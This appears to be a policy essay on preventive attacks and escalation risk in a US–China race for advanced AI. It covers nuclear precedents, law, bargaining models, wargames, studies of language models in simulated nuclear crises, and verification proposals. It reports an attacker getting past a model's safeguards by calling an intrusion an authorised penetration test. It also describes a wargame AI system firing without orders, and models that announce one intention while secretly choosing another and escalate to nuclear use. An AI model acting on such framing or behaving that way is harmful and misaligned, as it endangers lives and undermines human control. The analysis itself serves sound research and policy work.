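In the RAND working paper *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) compare three scenarios and judge war unlikely overall. They consider it relatively more likely if a state that already has AGI is trying to keep its monopoly than if another state is trying to prevent a monopoly. Most contributors to this debate assume instead that a country would attack because it is falling behind.

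If they are right, a responder that is about to match the rival may be in more danger than one that is far behind. It would have to protect its own data centres as well as decide whether to attack the rival's. But governments have never faced this situation with AI, so the ranking rests on political reasoning and comparisons with other technologies.

The newsletter Import AI infers from a later version of the paper that the risk of attack depends on whether leaders believe in very powerful AI. Experts who persuade them of its importance may therefore make an attack more likely. Keeping leaders ignorant would hardly be safer, though, since a surprise could frighten them more than years of accurate briefings.

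### What happened with nuclear programmes

Nuclear programmes are the closest precedents for preventive action, because governments had to decide whether to attack a rival before a new technology changed the balance of power. But unlike a country that loses its uranium or plutonium and has to produce more, a country that loses a data centre may still have the AI model's weights.

While only the United States had nuclear weapons, some Americans wanted to use them against the Soviet Union. Washington decided against this and did not try to delay the first Soviet bomb by force. NSC-68, a strategy paper that the Truman administration drew up in April 1950, again rejected preventive war. It estimated that an atomic attack alone would not make Moscow surrender, and that Soviet forces could still take over most of Europe and Asia. Restraint led to a long arms race with several dangerous crises,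 but an attack would probably have started another world war.

In 1963 and 1964 the United States considered attacking China's nuclear programme. President Kennedy had his envoy Averell Harriman ask the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, whether Moscow would help or at least tolerate American action, but Khrushchev showed no interest. In April 1964 a State Department study estimated that a strike would close the Chinese facilities for perhaps four or five years at best, and concluded that the danger from a Chinese bomb did not justify the political cost and military risk. In September President Johnson's senior advisers decided against an unprovoked attack, and China tested a bomb on 16 October.

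American intelligence had expected China's first nuclear bomb, tested in 1964, to use plutonium, but it used uranium. An attack on suspected plutonium plants could therefore have started a conflict without stopping the test. The United States did not attack, so it did not delay the bomb and had to live with another nuclear-armed rival. Less than eight years after the test, President Nixon visited Beijing to improve relations.

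In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad, before it began operating. The raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French engineer. Iraq never rebuilt the reactor. But French staff and international inspectors would have made it difficult to use Osirak for weapons, and after the raid Saddam Hussein greatly expanded a secret programme to enrich uranium. Historians still disagree about whether the attack delayed an Iraqi bomb or brought it closer. Iraq still had no bomb when the 1991 Gulf War and the inspections that followed ended the programme.

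Stuxnet, a computer worm widely attributed to the United States and Israel, was an attempt to delay Iran's nuclear program without bombing it. Around the end of 2009, it damaged about 1,000 of the roughly 9,000 centrifuges Iran had installed at Natanz to enrich uranium. Some American officials thought the wider sabotage campaign had delayed Iran by 18 months to two years, but several outside experts found little effect, because Iran replaced the machines and kept adding to its enriched uranium. The worm also spread to about 100,000 computers, many outside Iran, and the Iranian government invested more in its own cyber forces after the attack became public.

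Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, but that precedent is discouraging. The United States bombed Iran's main enrichment sites in June 2025, and the Pentagon estimated that this had delayed the programme by up to two years. Nine months later, Iran was bombing data centres in the Gulf. Iran also had no nuclear weapons to deter the first attack, whereas the United States and China both have them.

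In the cases where governments attacked, the delay that can be confidently credited to the attack was a few years at most. That might be valuable if the responder used the time to repair its software or negotiate. For AI, the delay might be much shorter. If the rival could restore its system in three weeks, the responder would have risked a war to gain three weeks for repairing its own software.

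### The law that applies without AI rules

Even without an AI treaty, international law restricts attacks on another state's AI systems. Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter forbids states from threatening or using force against each other. There are two main exceptions. The Security Council can authorise force, but the United States and China can each veto a resolution against itself. Article 51 also preserves a state's right to defend itself "if an armed attack occurs".

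Governments and lawyers disagree about whether a state may use force before an attack begins. Some read Article 51 of the UN Charter literally and say it may not. Others accept anticipatory self-defence, the use of force against an imminent attack. They often cite the case of the *Caroline*, an American steamer that British forces destroyed in 1837. The US secretary of state, Daniel Webster, wrote that the need for self-defence had to be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". In 2002 the Bush administration argued for a looser idea of imminence for terrorists and weapons of mass destruction, but many states rejected it.

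Mueller notes that a preemptive attack, against an enemy who is about to strike, may be legal, but a preventive one usually isn't. Bombing a rival's data centre because the rival might dominate the world in two years would be preventive. The UN Security Council unanimously condemned Israel's attack on the Osirak reactor as a violation of the UN Charter, although Israel said it had acted in self-defence.

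Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a bid for dominance through superintelligence could count as an act of war, so sabotage would be self-defence. Existing law gives them little support. In 1986 the International Court of Justice ruled, in a case between Nicaragua and the United States, that international law limits a state's armaments only where that state has accepted the limit. The Court said in 1996 that threatening force is illegal whenever using it would be, so a public threat to bomb data centres could break the law even if nobody carried it out. Hendrycks and Khoja expect norms to change once governments understand the danger. That may happen, but governments that hope to lead in AI have little reason to accept a rule that would permit attacks on them.

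Sabotage is harder to classify because states have not agreed when a cyber operation counts as force. Under a common test based on scale and effects, destroying equipment would probably count, while slowing a training run for a day might not. Sabotage that falls short of force can still break the rule against intervention, which forbids a state to coerce another on matters the other may decide for itself, such as its economic and technology policy.

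A state that has suffered an illegal act may respond with countermeasures, which are proportionate, non-forcible steps that would otherwise be illegal and that aim to make the other side stop. In the opening example, the rival broke no international rule merely by deploying the flaw-finding system. If it then used the system to disable another state's banks, that state might be entitled to disrupt the computers behind the attacks, provided it had identified the right country.

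Export controls usually raise fewer legal problems. In the Nicaragua case, the Court did not regard American economic pressure, including a trade embargo, as a breach of the rule against intervention. Trade agreements may still limit such measures, and China challenged the American chip controls at the World Trade Organization in December 2022. The United States says the controls protect its national security and that the organisation has no authority to judge this.

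The law on espionage is the least settled. No general treaty forbids spying in peacetime, although nearly every country punishes foreign spies under its own law. France holds that breaking into computers on its territory can violate its sovereignty, while Britain has denied that sovereignty creates a separate rule for cyber operations. The United States and China promised in 2015 not to steal trade secrets through cyber operations to help their own companies. That promise would cover stealing a commercial model and giving it to a domestic competitor, but not stealing the flaw-finding system from an intelligence service to protect banks. If the spy also damaged the rival's computers, the legal objections to sabotage would apply as well.

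## How a response can escalate into conflict

A response to a rival's deployment can start a larger conflict than the responder wanted. In the podcast Horns of a Dilemma (2026), Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs wargaming at Stanford's Hoover Institution, distinguishes deliberate, inadvertent and accidental escalation. The responder in the opening example would escalate deliberately if it bombed the rival's data centres. It would escalate inadvertently if it broke into the rival's laboratory only to look around and the rival, fearing sabotage, struck back. It would escalate accidentally if its own AI system fired on a ship without an order.

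### The commitment problem

War is destructive, so two rivals should usually prefer a bargain that reflects who would probably win. James Fearon argued in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) that a commitment problem can prevent such a bargain. A state that is growing stronger can promise not to exploit its future strength, but nothing will force it to keep that promise. The weakening side may therefore fight while it still has a good chance of winning. Robert Powell argued in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that large, rapid shifts in power lie behind several apparently different explanations for war.

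A simple model shows how large the shift has to be. Two sides divide something worth 1, such as influence over a disputed region, in each of two periods. The responder (A) expects to become weaker because the rival (B) has deployed a powerful AI system. If A fights now, it wins with probability p1, and the winner keeps everything in both periods. If A waits, its chance of winning falls to p2. War reduces A's total by cA and B's by cB.

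1. By fighting now, A can expect 2 × p1 − cA.
2. If A waits, the most B can offer it in the first period is everything, which is worth 1.
3. In the second period, B could expect 1 − p2 − cB from a war, so it will never leave A more than p2 + cB.
4. The best peace A can hope for is therefore worth 1 + p2 + cB.
5. No peace can satisfy A if 2 × p1 − cA is greater than 1 + p2 + cB. Rearranged, this means that 2 × p1 − p2 is greater than 1 + cA + cB.

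Suppose A has an 80% chance of winning now and war costs each side 0.1, so the right-hand side is 1.2. If A's chance will fall to 20%, the left-hand side is 1.4 and A fights. If it will fall only to 50%, the left-hand side is 1.1 and the two sides can avoid war. If the balance of power doesn't change, the left-hand side is p1, which can't exceed 1, so peace is always possible.

When A's chance of winning falls to 20% in the second period, both sides lose by fighting now. A expects 1.5 from a war now, and B expects 0.3. Both would do better if A received everything now and 0.6 later, which would leave B with 0.4. But in the second period B could expect 0.7 from a war, so it would have no reason to accept 0.4. A knows this and doesn't believe the offer.

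Even the smaller shift can lead to war if A expects harsh treatment. Once A's chance of winning falls to 50%, B might leave A only 0.4, which is what A could expect from fighting in the second period. Peace would then be worth 1.4 in total to A, less than the 1.5 it expects from fighting now.

A responder would rarely know p2, because it can't be sure what the rival's AI will be able to do. With these costs and an 80% chance of winning now, A fights if it expects its later chance to be below 40%. Suppose it thinks that chance will be either 20% or 50%. It fights if it considers 20% more than one-third likely, so it may start a war even when it thinks 50% is more likely. Uncertainty can also prevent a war, if the true figure is 20% but A thinks 50% is more than two-thirds likely. B can't easily reassure A, because B would claim the shift was small whether or not this was true.

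In the model, an attack may make little sense if copies of the rival's system would survive. A's chance of success now might then be only 60%, so the left-hand side could never exceed 1.2, and A would not have to fight even if it expected to have no chance later. Good defences also help by raising p2, because a country that can keep its banks and power stations running through an attack has less reason to fear the future.

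The only state with AGI can face the same pressure, since its chance of winning is high now and will fall as others catch up. This may be why Burdette and Demelash think it is more likely to attack than its rivals are.

A similar pressure could arise during a war. In Keating's *How AI could make wars go nuclear* (2026), James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace says that if AI helped the United States quickly win a war over Taiwan, China would be under pressure to use nuclear weapons at once.

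### The security dilemma

Two states can also fight because each misreads the other, whereas in the commitment problem the weakening side may understand its rival perfectly well. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), Robert Jervis explained that the steps a state takes to make itself safer often make other states less safe. Those states respond in kind, and everyone becomes more frightened even though nobody wanted to attack. The danger is greatest when attacking is easier than defending and other states can't tell preparations for one from preparations for the other.

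The flaw-finding system meets both conditions. Attackers seem to have the advantage for now, and a copy acquired for defence also works for attack. Spying creates the same problem. The responder may need secret access to the rival's laboratory to learn whether the rival is about to deploy something worse. The same access would let the responder delete the model or corrupt its training. If the rival discovers the intruder, it can see how far the intruder got, but not whether the intruder's government intended to spy or to sabotage.

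Suppose the rival assumes that the responder is planning sabotage, and plants its own hidden access in the responder's power grid so that it can retaliate. The responder finds the hidden access and concludes that the rival was planning an attack all along. A public doctrine of sabotage, such as Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), would make the rival's assumption more reasonable.

Columbia University's Jason Healey and Jack Snyder think the main cyber powers are already in such a spiral. In *Persistent Engagement and the Illusion of Cyber Equilibrium* (2026), they explain that a security dilemma can settle into a stable balance when a dollar spent on defence more than offsets a dollar spent on attack. They see nothing like that in cyberspace and don't expect it soon, partly because the main rivals all consider offence a vital tool.

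A rival is unlikely to mistake manual switches and offline backups for preparations to attack, because nobody can attack a foreign country with them. Reassuring a rival about espionage is harder, because spies who revealed their purpose would lose their access.

### Misattribution and speed

A responder may also retaliate against the wrong country. In early July 2026, an attacker used up to eight AI agents against Taiwan's government for four days. The agents mapped 21 government systems, broke into at least 85 accounts and copied more than 2,500 personnel records, then turned to the nuclear safety agency and several energy companies. *Dark models* (Lee, 2026) reports that the attacker got past the AI model's safeguards by describing the operation as an authorised penetration test. The Israeli security company Dream, which described the attack in August, could not determine which model the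 attacker used. Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed the intrusion without naming the source of the attack.

Identifying the model would not have identified the attacker either, because a Chinese intelligence officer, a Russian criminal and an American teenager can all download the same open-weight model. The developer of a closed model may have records of an attacker's requests and account. When an attacker runs an open-weight model on private computers, no one else has such records. Lee adds that the companies behind Chinese models do not report criminal incidents involving their products.

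Attacks planned by people also take time to trace. Lee describes a Chinese contractor group that began scanning foreign networks in May 2018 for clients including China's Ministry of State Security and its armed forces. The US Justice Department seized the group's internet domains in August 2026. AI agents worsen the problem because they do their damage in days, before the investigation has properly begun. The players in Robot Insurgency, by contrast, learned within a week who had attacked them.

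Leaders who have to respond before they have evidence of who attacked them will probably blame whomever they already suspect. If they retaliate whenever they are 80% sure, and their estimates are accurate, about one in five retaliations will hit the wrong country. A third party that wants two rivals to fight could exploit this by attacking one of them with the other's model.

Automated responses could leave people even less time. Paul Scharre of CNAS, cited by Keating, compares a possible "flash war" to the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010. Trading programs reacting to each other helped push the Dow Jones index down by nearly 9% within minutes, and it recovered in less than an hour. An exchange can suspend trading when prices fall too fast, but two hostile armed forces have no shared authority that can suspend both sides' systems.

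Even an AI system that works as designed can leave a rival less time to decide how to respond. Stephen Herzog of the Middlebury Institute described a scenario to Keating in which the United States tries to hit a Chinese target with a conventionally armed long-range missile, but the launch fails. An AI battle management system then picks the nearest alternative launcher, a submarine just off the Chinese coast. The choice is efficient, but China would have seconds instead of minutes to decide whether it was under nuclear attack. The United States might have trouble judging a Chinese launch too, because China has missiles that can carry either conventional or nuclear warheads.

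### Hasty deployment of an untested system

A responder that feels it is falling behind may deploy its own system before testing it properly. Keating took part in a Hoover Institution wargame about this risk in autumn 2025, in which congressional staffers and China experts played senior Chinese military leaders during a crisis over Taiwan. The commander of a Chinese naval force asked to turn on a new AI system that could coordinate the defences of every ship in the region. The system had reached 95% accuracy in tests but had never been used in combat.

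The players approved the system but required a human to give the final order to fire. A few days later in the game, the system malfunctioned, fired on an American ship and killed several people on board. American ships began joint patrols with Taiwan's navy, and Chinese intelligence reported that the US president was close to a formal alliance with Taiwan.

A system that is 95% accurate is still likely to make a mistake when it judges many targets. If it judges 20 approaching ships and aircraft, and each judgement has an independent 5% chance of being wrong, it will make at least one mistake about 64% of the time. A human who checks each target could correct some of these mistakes, but only if the system follows the human's orders. Rebecca Hersman of the Centre for the Governance of AI told Keating that meaningful human control requires, at a minimum, that a system "will not exceed the authority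 that it has been given".

The malfunction came from the game's script, so the wargame doesn't show how often such systems would fail. The players' decisions are more informative. Every group kept a human in control, however dangerous the crisis became, but Keating's cautious group turned on an untested weapon in the middle of a crisis.

A government might remove human control to make a threat more believable. In a 2019 paper that Keating describes, the political scientist Michael Horowitz imagined the Cuban Missile Crisis with modern AI. President Kennedy could have programmed the navy's weapons to fire on any Soviet ship that crossed the American blockade. Soviet leaders would have had less reason to doubt his threat, but Kennedy would have had to trust the machines with every ambiguous incident. During the real crisis, officers on a Soviet submarine that had lost contact with Moscow nearly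 fired a nuclear torpedo at American ships before deciding against it.

### What language models do in simulated crises

Officials may also ask AI for advice on how to respond. Keating notes that the top American general in South Korea told reporters he regularly consulted ChatGPT about command decisions. Researchers have therefore tested how language models behave in imaginary crises.

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, an early study by Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), tested three OpenAI models, Anthropic's Claude 2 and Meta's Llama-2-Chat. In each simulation, one model played all eight imaginary countries for 14 turns, choosing from 27 kinds of action. Some simulations began peacefully, and others began after an invasion or a cyberattack. All five models tended to escalate, often unpredictably, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.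 These models are now obsolete, and the study had no human players for comparison.

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared how language models and 214 national security experts, working in teams, responded to the same fictional crisis between the United States and China. The experts and the models broadly agreed, but the models could be more aggressive, and changes in the scenario strongly affected them. Telling the models that the players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths did not significantly change the models' choices.

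In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London tested newer models in a longer game. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers in 21 games, with a total of 329 turns. Each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. They had 30 options, from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The game occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more violent one, and the opponent could not tell that this was an accident.

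Both sides made nuclear threats or similar signals in 95% of the games. The models differed more in how far they went beyond that:

| Model | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons or went further | Games in which it threatened strategic nuclear strikes or went further | Games in which it launched all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
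| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out nuclear war. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because an accident escalated an already extreme choice.

Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's behaviour most. In games without one, it rarely used nuclear weapons and lost every game against the other models. With a deadline, it used them in every game and won 75%. Its earlier restraint had led its opponents to predict more restraint, so they were unprepared. A government that tests an AI adviser only in unhurried conditions could therefore badly misjudge its advice in an emergency. Payne acknowledges, however, that the games with deadlines also had different scenarios, so the deadline may not explain the whole change.

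Threats seldom worked, and the opponent de-escalated after only a quarter of the 268 nuclear-level actions. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing. The mildest choice any model made was to return to the starting position, which accounted for 6.9% of all actions.

In every game between a rising power and a declining one, the models argued for acting before the balance shifted, as the commitment problem would predict. But this is weak evidence, because the scenario text included a statement that the opportunity might not come again. In one game, Claude cited that statement as its reason for acting decisively.

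A small test reported in September 2026 had quite different results. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) had AI players lead two nuclear powers with an old border dispute. The players avoided war, though they carried out nuclear demonstrations. When League and Dawson gave one country new tactical nuclear weapons, the players again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. They used nuclear weapons only when League and Dawson told that country to resolve the dispute on its own terms.

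League and Dawson suspect that a game's goals matter more than any natural aggression in the models. They ran each version only a few times, and their players could also describe moves freely instead of choosing from a menu, so they can't say which difference from Payne's game mattered. The researchers Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie blame the models' training texts, which contain far more about threats and deterrence than about calming a crisis. Keating reports that Schneider has also seen popular chatbots escalate, while other researchers have found prompts that make them more restrained.

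League and Dawson's explanation would be only partly reassuring, because a government in a crisis is very likely to give its AI adviser a goal, such as keeping the rival from gaining an advantage. The government could also ask for the option least likely to lead to war and compare the two answers. It should be wary of familiar-sounding advice. In League and Dawson's Napoleonic wargames, the AI playing France invaded Russia in 1812 regardless of what had happened earlier in the game. A model might similarly respond to a rival's AI deployment by repeating moves from the Cold War.

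None of these experiments shows that a government would follow a model's advice. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that no government is likely to let a machine decide on a nuclear launch. It predicts that AI will instead make war more likely through arms races, miscalculation and the speed of machines.

### Does constant disruption make cyberspace more stable?

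The United States has spent eight years testing a more optimistic view of cyber conflict. Under a strategy called persistent engagement, US Cyber Command continuously disrupts its adversaries' operations instead of waiting for them to attack. Michael Fischerkeller, Emily Goldman and Richard Harknett, who developed the supporting theory, argue that rival cyber forces are always in contact because all countries' networks are connected, and that holding back gives up the initiative. They also argue that each side learns from repeated moves and countermoves what the other will tolerate.

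In 2019, Fischerkeller and Harknett described the result in Lawfare as "agreed competition". States seem to have tacitly accepted cyber operations as long as these do not have the effects of an armed attack. A review of the theory in War on the Rocks cites China's theft of aircraft designs and the destruction of Iranian centrifuges by the United States and Israel as examples. If the theory is right, the responder could repeatedly interrupt the flaw-finding system without much risk of war, as long as the effects stayed below those of an armed attack.

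Healey and Snyder accept that disruption may stop some operations but doubt that it will make cyberspace stable. A stable system corrects disturbances, as a thermostat does. In cyberspace, they argue, each side considers its own moves acceptable and the other's treacherous, so retaliation is more likely to provoke further retaliation. According to American intelligence, Vladimir Putin interfered in the 2016 US election partly because he thought the United States was behind the Panama Papers leak and the Olympic doping scandal. The interference then outraged Americans.

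Whether a response escalates into conflict depends largely on what the rivals want. Healey and Snyder describe a balanced competition in which neither side expects to dominate, and each holds back because it would lose more than it gained by escalating. In a competition for dominance, both sides take greater risks before giving way because losing would be so damaging. Healey and Snyder see the United States moving towards competition for dominance, and quote a senior Pentagon official who said the country "must dominate the cyber domain". A rival's AI deployment could push both sides further towards such a competition if they believe it might bring a decisive strategic advantage.

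Healey and Snyder point out that hostile cyber activity has not obviously declined since the strategy of persistent engagement began. They credit political pressure for one of the steepest drops on record, when China greatly reduced its commercial cyber espionage after the Obama administration repeatedly raised the issue. By 2018, American officials were accusing China of breaking its promise, so that drop may not have lasted. The lack of an obvious decline does not prove that persistent engagement failed, because attacks might have increased even more without it.

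*A Rejoinder to Healey and Snyder* (Fischerkeller, Goldman and Harknett, 2026) replied in October that the theory now permeates many countries' cyber strategies. This shows that governments find the theory useful, but not that it calms their rivals. Its spread may also make it harder to test, because fewer countries without it remain for comparison.

The evidence doesn't settle the dispute, but one of Healey's suggestions would help any responder. In 2018 he urged Cyber Command to say how long its approach would take to work and what would count as failure. A responder that plans to disrupt the flaw-finding system could decide in advance to stop if intrusions haven't fallen after three months. Without such a limit, its officials could treat each failure as a reason for a stronger attack.

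### Why escalation may not follow

Cyber operations have rarely led to war. Lee reports that Taiwan's government networks faced an average of 2.63 million intrusion attempts a day in 2025, up from 2.4 million in 2024. When he met officials and business leaders there in July 2026, they mentioned such figures without much alarm. Most of these attempts presumably failed, and many were probably automatic scans, but China and Taiwan have lived with a huge number of hostile acts without fighting.

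Healey and Jervis (2020), in *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability*, argue that the effect of cyber operations depends on the political situation. They describe four mechanisms:

- Pressure release: states use cyber operations as a substitute for more dangerous ones.
- Spark: a cyber conflict causes a serious crisis between states.
- Pull out the big guns: the threat of armed conflict tempts states into more aggressive cyber operations, which their targets are less willing to tolerate.
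- Escalation inversion: states that already expect a war use cyber weapons early, because these work best by surprise, and thereby bring the war closer.

Only pressure release makes war less likely. It works best when relations are fairly calm, and most of the peaceful examples come from such times. Healey and Snyder warn that competition for colonies seemed to release tension between the European powers for three decades before the First World War but failed to prevent the war.

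The limited effects of past cyberattacks may also have helped keep the peace. *The End of the Gray Zone?* (Bahrami, Chang and colleagues, 2026) cites political scientist Lennart Maschmeyer's "subversive trilemma", in which an attacker who wants more speed, damage or control usually has to give up some of the other two. Like Sulmeyer, Bahrami and colleagues expect AI to relax the limits that depend on human labour.

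One proposal is to compare the speed of attack with the speed of recovery. If an attacker disables two substations a day and engineers can restore three, each power cut is brief. If AI lets the attacker disable five a day, the number out of service grows by two every day, and the disruption becomes lasting. The peaceful record of cyber conflict would then be a poor guide to the risk of escalation, because the attacks would do the kind of damage that has led to war in the past.

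A state can threaten to use a nuclear weapon without making it less effective, but a state that reveals a cyber weapon helps its target block it. The responder therefore can't easily show the rival what it could do and then wait for a reply. It may have to choose between using the weapon and keeping it secret. This makes a crisis look more dangerous because it removes a useful step between a protest and an attack.

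The cost of war is a stronger reason for restraint. In the two-period model, A fought when its chance of winning was about to fall from 80% to 20% and war cost each side 0.1, where 1 is the value of everything the two sides divide in one period. If war cost each side 0.2 or more, A could accept some peaceful division. If the combined costs were at least 1, no shift in power could make war A's only rational choice, and an all-out war between nuclear powers would cost far more than that.

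The prospect of a destructive war may not deter leaders who expect a cyberattack or a single strike on a data centre to stay limited, and they may be wrong about that. It also does less to prevent accidents, because a weapon can malfunction and fire regardless of how much damage a war would do. Both governments would then, however, have a strong reason to find out what happened before firing back.

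## Agreement and restraint between rivals

Before retaliating, a government that suspects an attack can ask its rival what happened. A channel for such questions is the easiest kind of cooperation to set up, because it doesn't limit anyone's AI. Rivals can also agree to limit their AI, before or after one of them deploys a system. A leading state can limit its own AI without an agreement, to reassure the others.

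| Kind of cooperation | What the leading state has to do | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement before deployment | Meet shared conditions before using a new system | Proving that it complies |
| Agreement after deployment | Give up some or all uses of a system it already has | Its price, and hidden copies |
| Unilateral restraint | Make it hard for itself to dominate others | Rivals may not believe it |
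| Crisis communication | Explain incidents quickly | Someone has to answer honestly |

### Why Belfield preferred an agreement before deployment

Belfield called an agreement before deployment the least bad option, mainly because he thought coercion could lead to war and doubted that a great power that felt threatened would accept a rival's deployment. On the second point, he cited the political scientist Graham Allison, who studied 16 cases in which a rising power challenged a leading one and found that 12 ended in war. Historians dispute Allison's choice of cases, and Belfield mentioned exceptions, such as Britain's peaceful loss of its leading position to the United States.

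Belfield's agreement has two main clauses. The first forbids either side from deploying advanced AI until it can prove that the system does what its developers intend. Belfield expected wide support for this, since almost nobody wants to lose control of an AI system. But the two sides would have to agree on what counts as proof, and no existing test can provide that proof.

The second clause limits what the system may be used for. Both sides would probably accept medical research or better solar panels, but neither would accept a system built to spread the other's ideology. Many other uses are harder to classify. Research in fundamental physics might lead to a new source of energy or a new weapon, and even a method for deflecting asteroids could have military uses. The flaw-finding system is also hard to classify because it can be used for both defence and attack.

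Belfield was unsure whether either side could prove that it was keeping such an agreement.

### What inspectors could check

Chips are probably the easiest thing to count, since only a few companies can make the most advanced ones. Inspectors could compare the makers' sales with the chips that each data centre declares. The count would still miss smuggled chips.

Large data centres are hard to hide. One with 100,000 modern AI chips draws more than 100 megawatts, and satellites can detect its cooling equipment and the heat it gives off. A system that runs on 5,000 chips needs only about a twentieth as much power, so it could run unnoticed in an ordinary commercial data centre.

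Belfield suggests checking training runs by having each side give notice of large ones or ask for approval. In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to catch undeclared runs. Chips would occasionally save a record of the weights they were working on, and inspectors would check whether the records on a sample of chips matched the training the developer had declared. This would work only if inspectors knew where the chips were.

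Inspectors could also track where AI researchers work and interview them to look for inconsistencies in their accounts. Insiders have exposed programmes that inspectors never saw. For example, Western governments understood the secret Soviet biological weapons programme only after scientists defected.

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, explain that a rival needs to verify both that the AI systems it knows about are harmless and that there are no dangerous ones it doesn't know about. Inspections at declared sites help with the first, but inspectors wouldn't visit a secret site unless someone led them to it. If a state breaks the rules at one of its 20 declared data centres, and inspectors visit five at random each year, they have a 25% chance of visiting the right one in any year and about a 58% chance over three years.

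Limits on use are harder to check than limits on training, because a model can switch from permitted to forbidden work on the same hardware. Belfield suggests borrowing from permissive action links, the locks that stop anyone from firing a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Two countries could each hold a key, so some uses of a large computing cluster could start only if both agreed. That would give each government a veto over the other's most important computers, which neither is likely to accept soon.

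Rivals could also build advanced AI together, as countries do physics research together at CERN. Each would see the work directly, but would also have to share its best methods with a competitor.

### Why an agreement is harder after deployment

Restraint is harder for a rival to accept after deployment, because it must then give up a system that already works, and that officials, generals and companies may depend on, rather than a future benefit that may never come. Few states have surrendered a powerful weapon under their own control. South Africa dismantled its six nuclear bombs around 1990, but its conflict with its neighbours was ending and it had no nuclear rival.

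A responder may have to offer something in return for such a concession. If the flaw-finding system is worth 10 units a year to the rival and does the responder 30 units of damage a year, any compensation worth between 10 and 30 units a year would leave both better off. Washington could offer chips or an end to sanctions, for example. But the rival might accept the deal and secretly keep a copy of the system. It might also expect compensation again for its next system.

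The two sides would do better to bargain over how the system is used than over whether it exists. The rival could promise not to use it to attack banks, hospitals or nuclear command networks. Victims could notice an attack, although they might not be able to prove who was responsible. The United States and China made this kind of agreement in 2015, when they promised not to engage in commercial cyber espionage, and it seems to have reduced the spying for a while.

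Agreement may become easier once both sides have the system, because each can then offer the other the same concession. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to their first limits on long-range nuclear missiles in 1972, when both already had large arsenals. A responder with a matching system might therefore get better terms, provided that acquiring it has not started a new round of the race.

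### When cooperation is rational

RAND's *The Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) summarises a game-theoretic study which finds that the race between the United States and China could be a prisoner's dilemma. In such a dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither raced. Each government may push ahead because it fears that slowing down would give the other a decisive edge. The two could cooperate if they concluded that the risks of faster development outweighed any first-mover advantage.

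Supporters of racing have in mind a prisoner's dilemma in which each government values racing alone at 4, mutual restraint at 3, a race between both at 2 and being left behind at 0. If both governments came to think that a rushed AGI might escape control, they might value racing alone at only 2 and a race between both at 1. Holding back would then be the best reply to a rival that holds back. Racing would still be the best reply to a rival that races, so each government would need to be more than 50% confident that the other would hold back. Both governments would have to change their view, because one that kept the original values would do better by racing whatever its rival did.

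Governments also make this choice repeatedly, so each can respond to cheating. With the original values, suppose each side values each month 10% less than the one before, and that both race for good once one of them is caught cheating. A government then does better by keeping the agreement if the other would discover cheating within six months, but does better by cheating if discovery would take seven. Better inspections can therefore make an agreement possible even between governments that would both like to win. But if seven months of secret work were enough to gain a decisive strategic advantage, the other government would resume racing too late.

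### Plan A

The most detailed proposal for a negotiated slowdown is *AI 2040*, published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a research group. The group is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a race to superintelligence ends in human extinction or an extreme concentration of power. Its new scenario, "Plan A", describes what the group thinks governments should do instead.

In the scenario, the United States and China reach a deal in 2029, shortly before superintelligence would otherwise have arrived in 2030. Governments make all AI research public, so other countries can see what developers are doing and enforce limits on it. Dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders and then advance slowly together, reaching superintelligence only in 2040. The countries also deliberately enter a state of "mutually assured compute destruction", which resembles MAIM in that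 each side stands to lose its computing power.

Publishing everything would reduce the fear that a rival is about to pull ahead in secret. But it would also help cheats, because a hidden project could read all the published research while sharing none of its own. The deal would therefore depend heavily on finding hidden chips. The group covers covert projects, verification and how the deal might break down in separate supplements.

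In announcing *AI 2040*, Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) stress that its plan is a recommendation, not a prediction, though they consider it plausible enough to aim for. They wrote it as a story because they think most AI policies prove unworkable when someone tries to describe in detail how they would succeed. Even in the story, governments carry out the plan imperfectly and only just in time.

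One reader, Tóth Csaba, commented that the plan assumes political leaders will see AI much as safety researchers do by 2028. This is a serious difficulty, since Trump opposes global AI rules and leaves office in January 2029, so the deal would almost certainly depend on his successor. Tóth also doubted that a government which believed in superintelligence would leave it to private companies, and thought that one which didn't would have no reason to make a deal with China. That last claim is too strong, because a government can want limits on AI for fear of cyberattacks alone.

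### Would rules bind the United States more than China?

Dodge and Hochberg (2026) reject AI arms control altogether in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*. Michaela Dodge works at the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, and Michael Hochberg is a physicist who has founded several semiconductor companies. They argue that American and Chinese goals for the world conflict, and that no treaty can remove a rivalry that is more about politics than technology.

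Their main argument is that if the United States signed a treaty, American courts and agencies would generally make companies obey it, while in China the Communist Party stands above the law and would make sure that developers did not comply. They compare this with Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet Union's record in nuclear arms control. A treaty could also leave the side that complied knowing less about the forbidden weapons, because it would stop studying them while the side that cheated continued.

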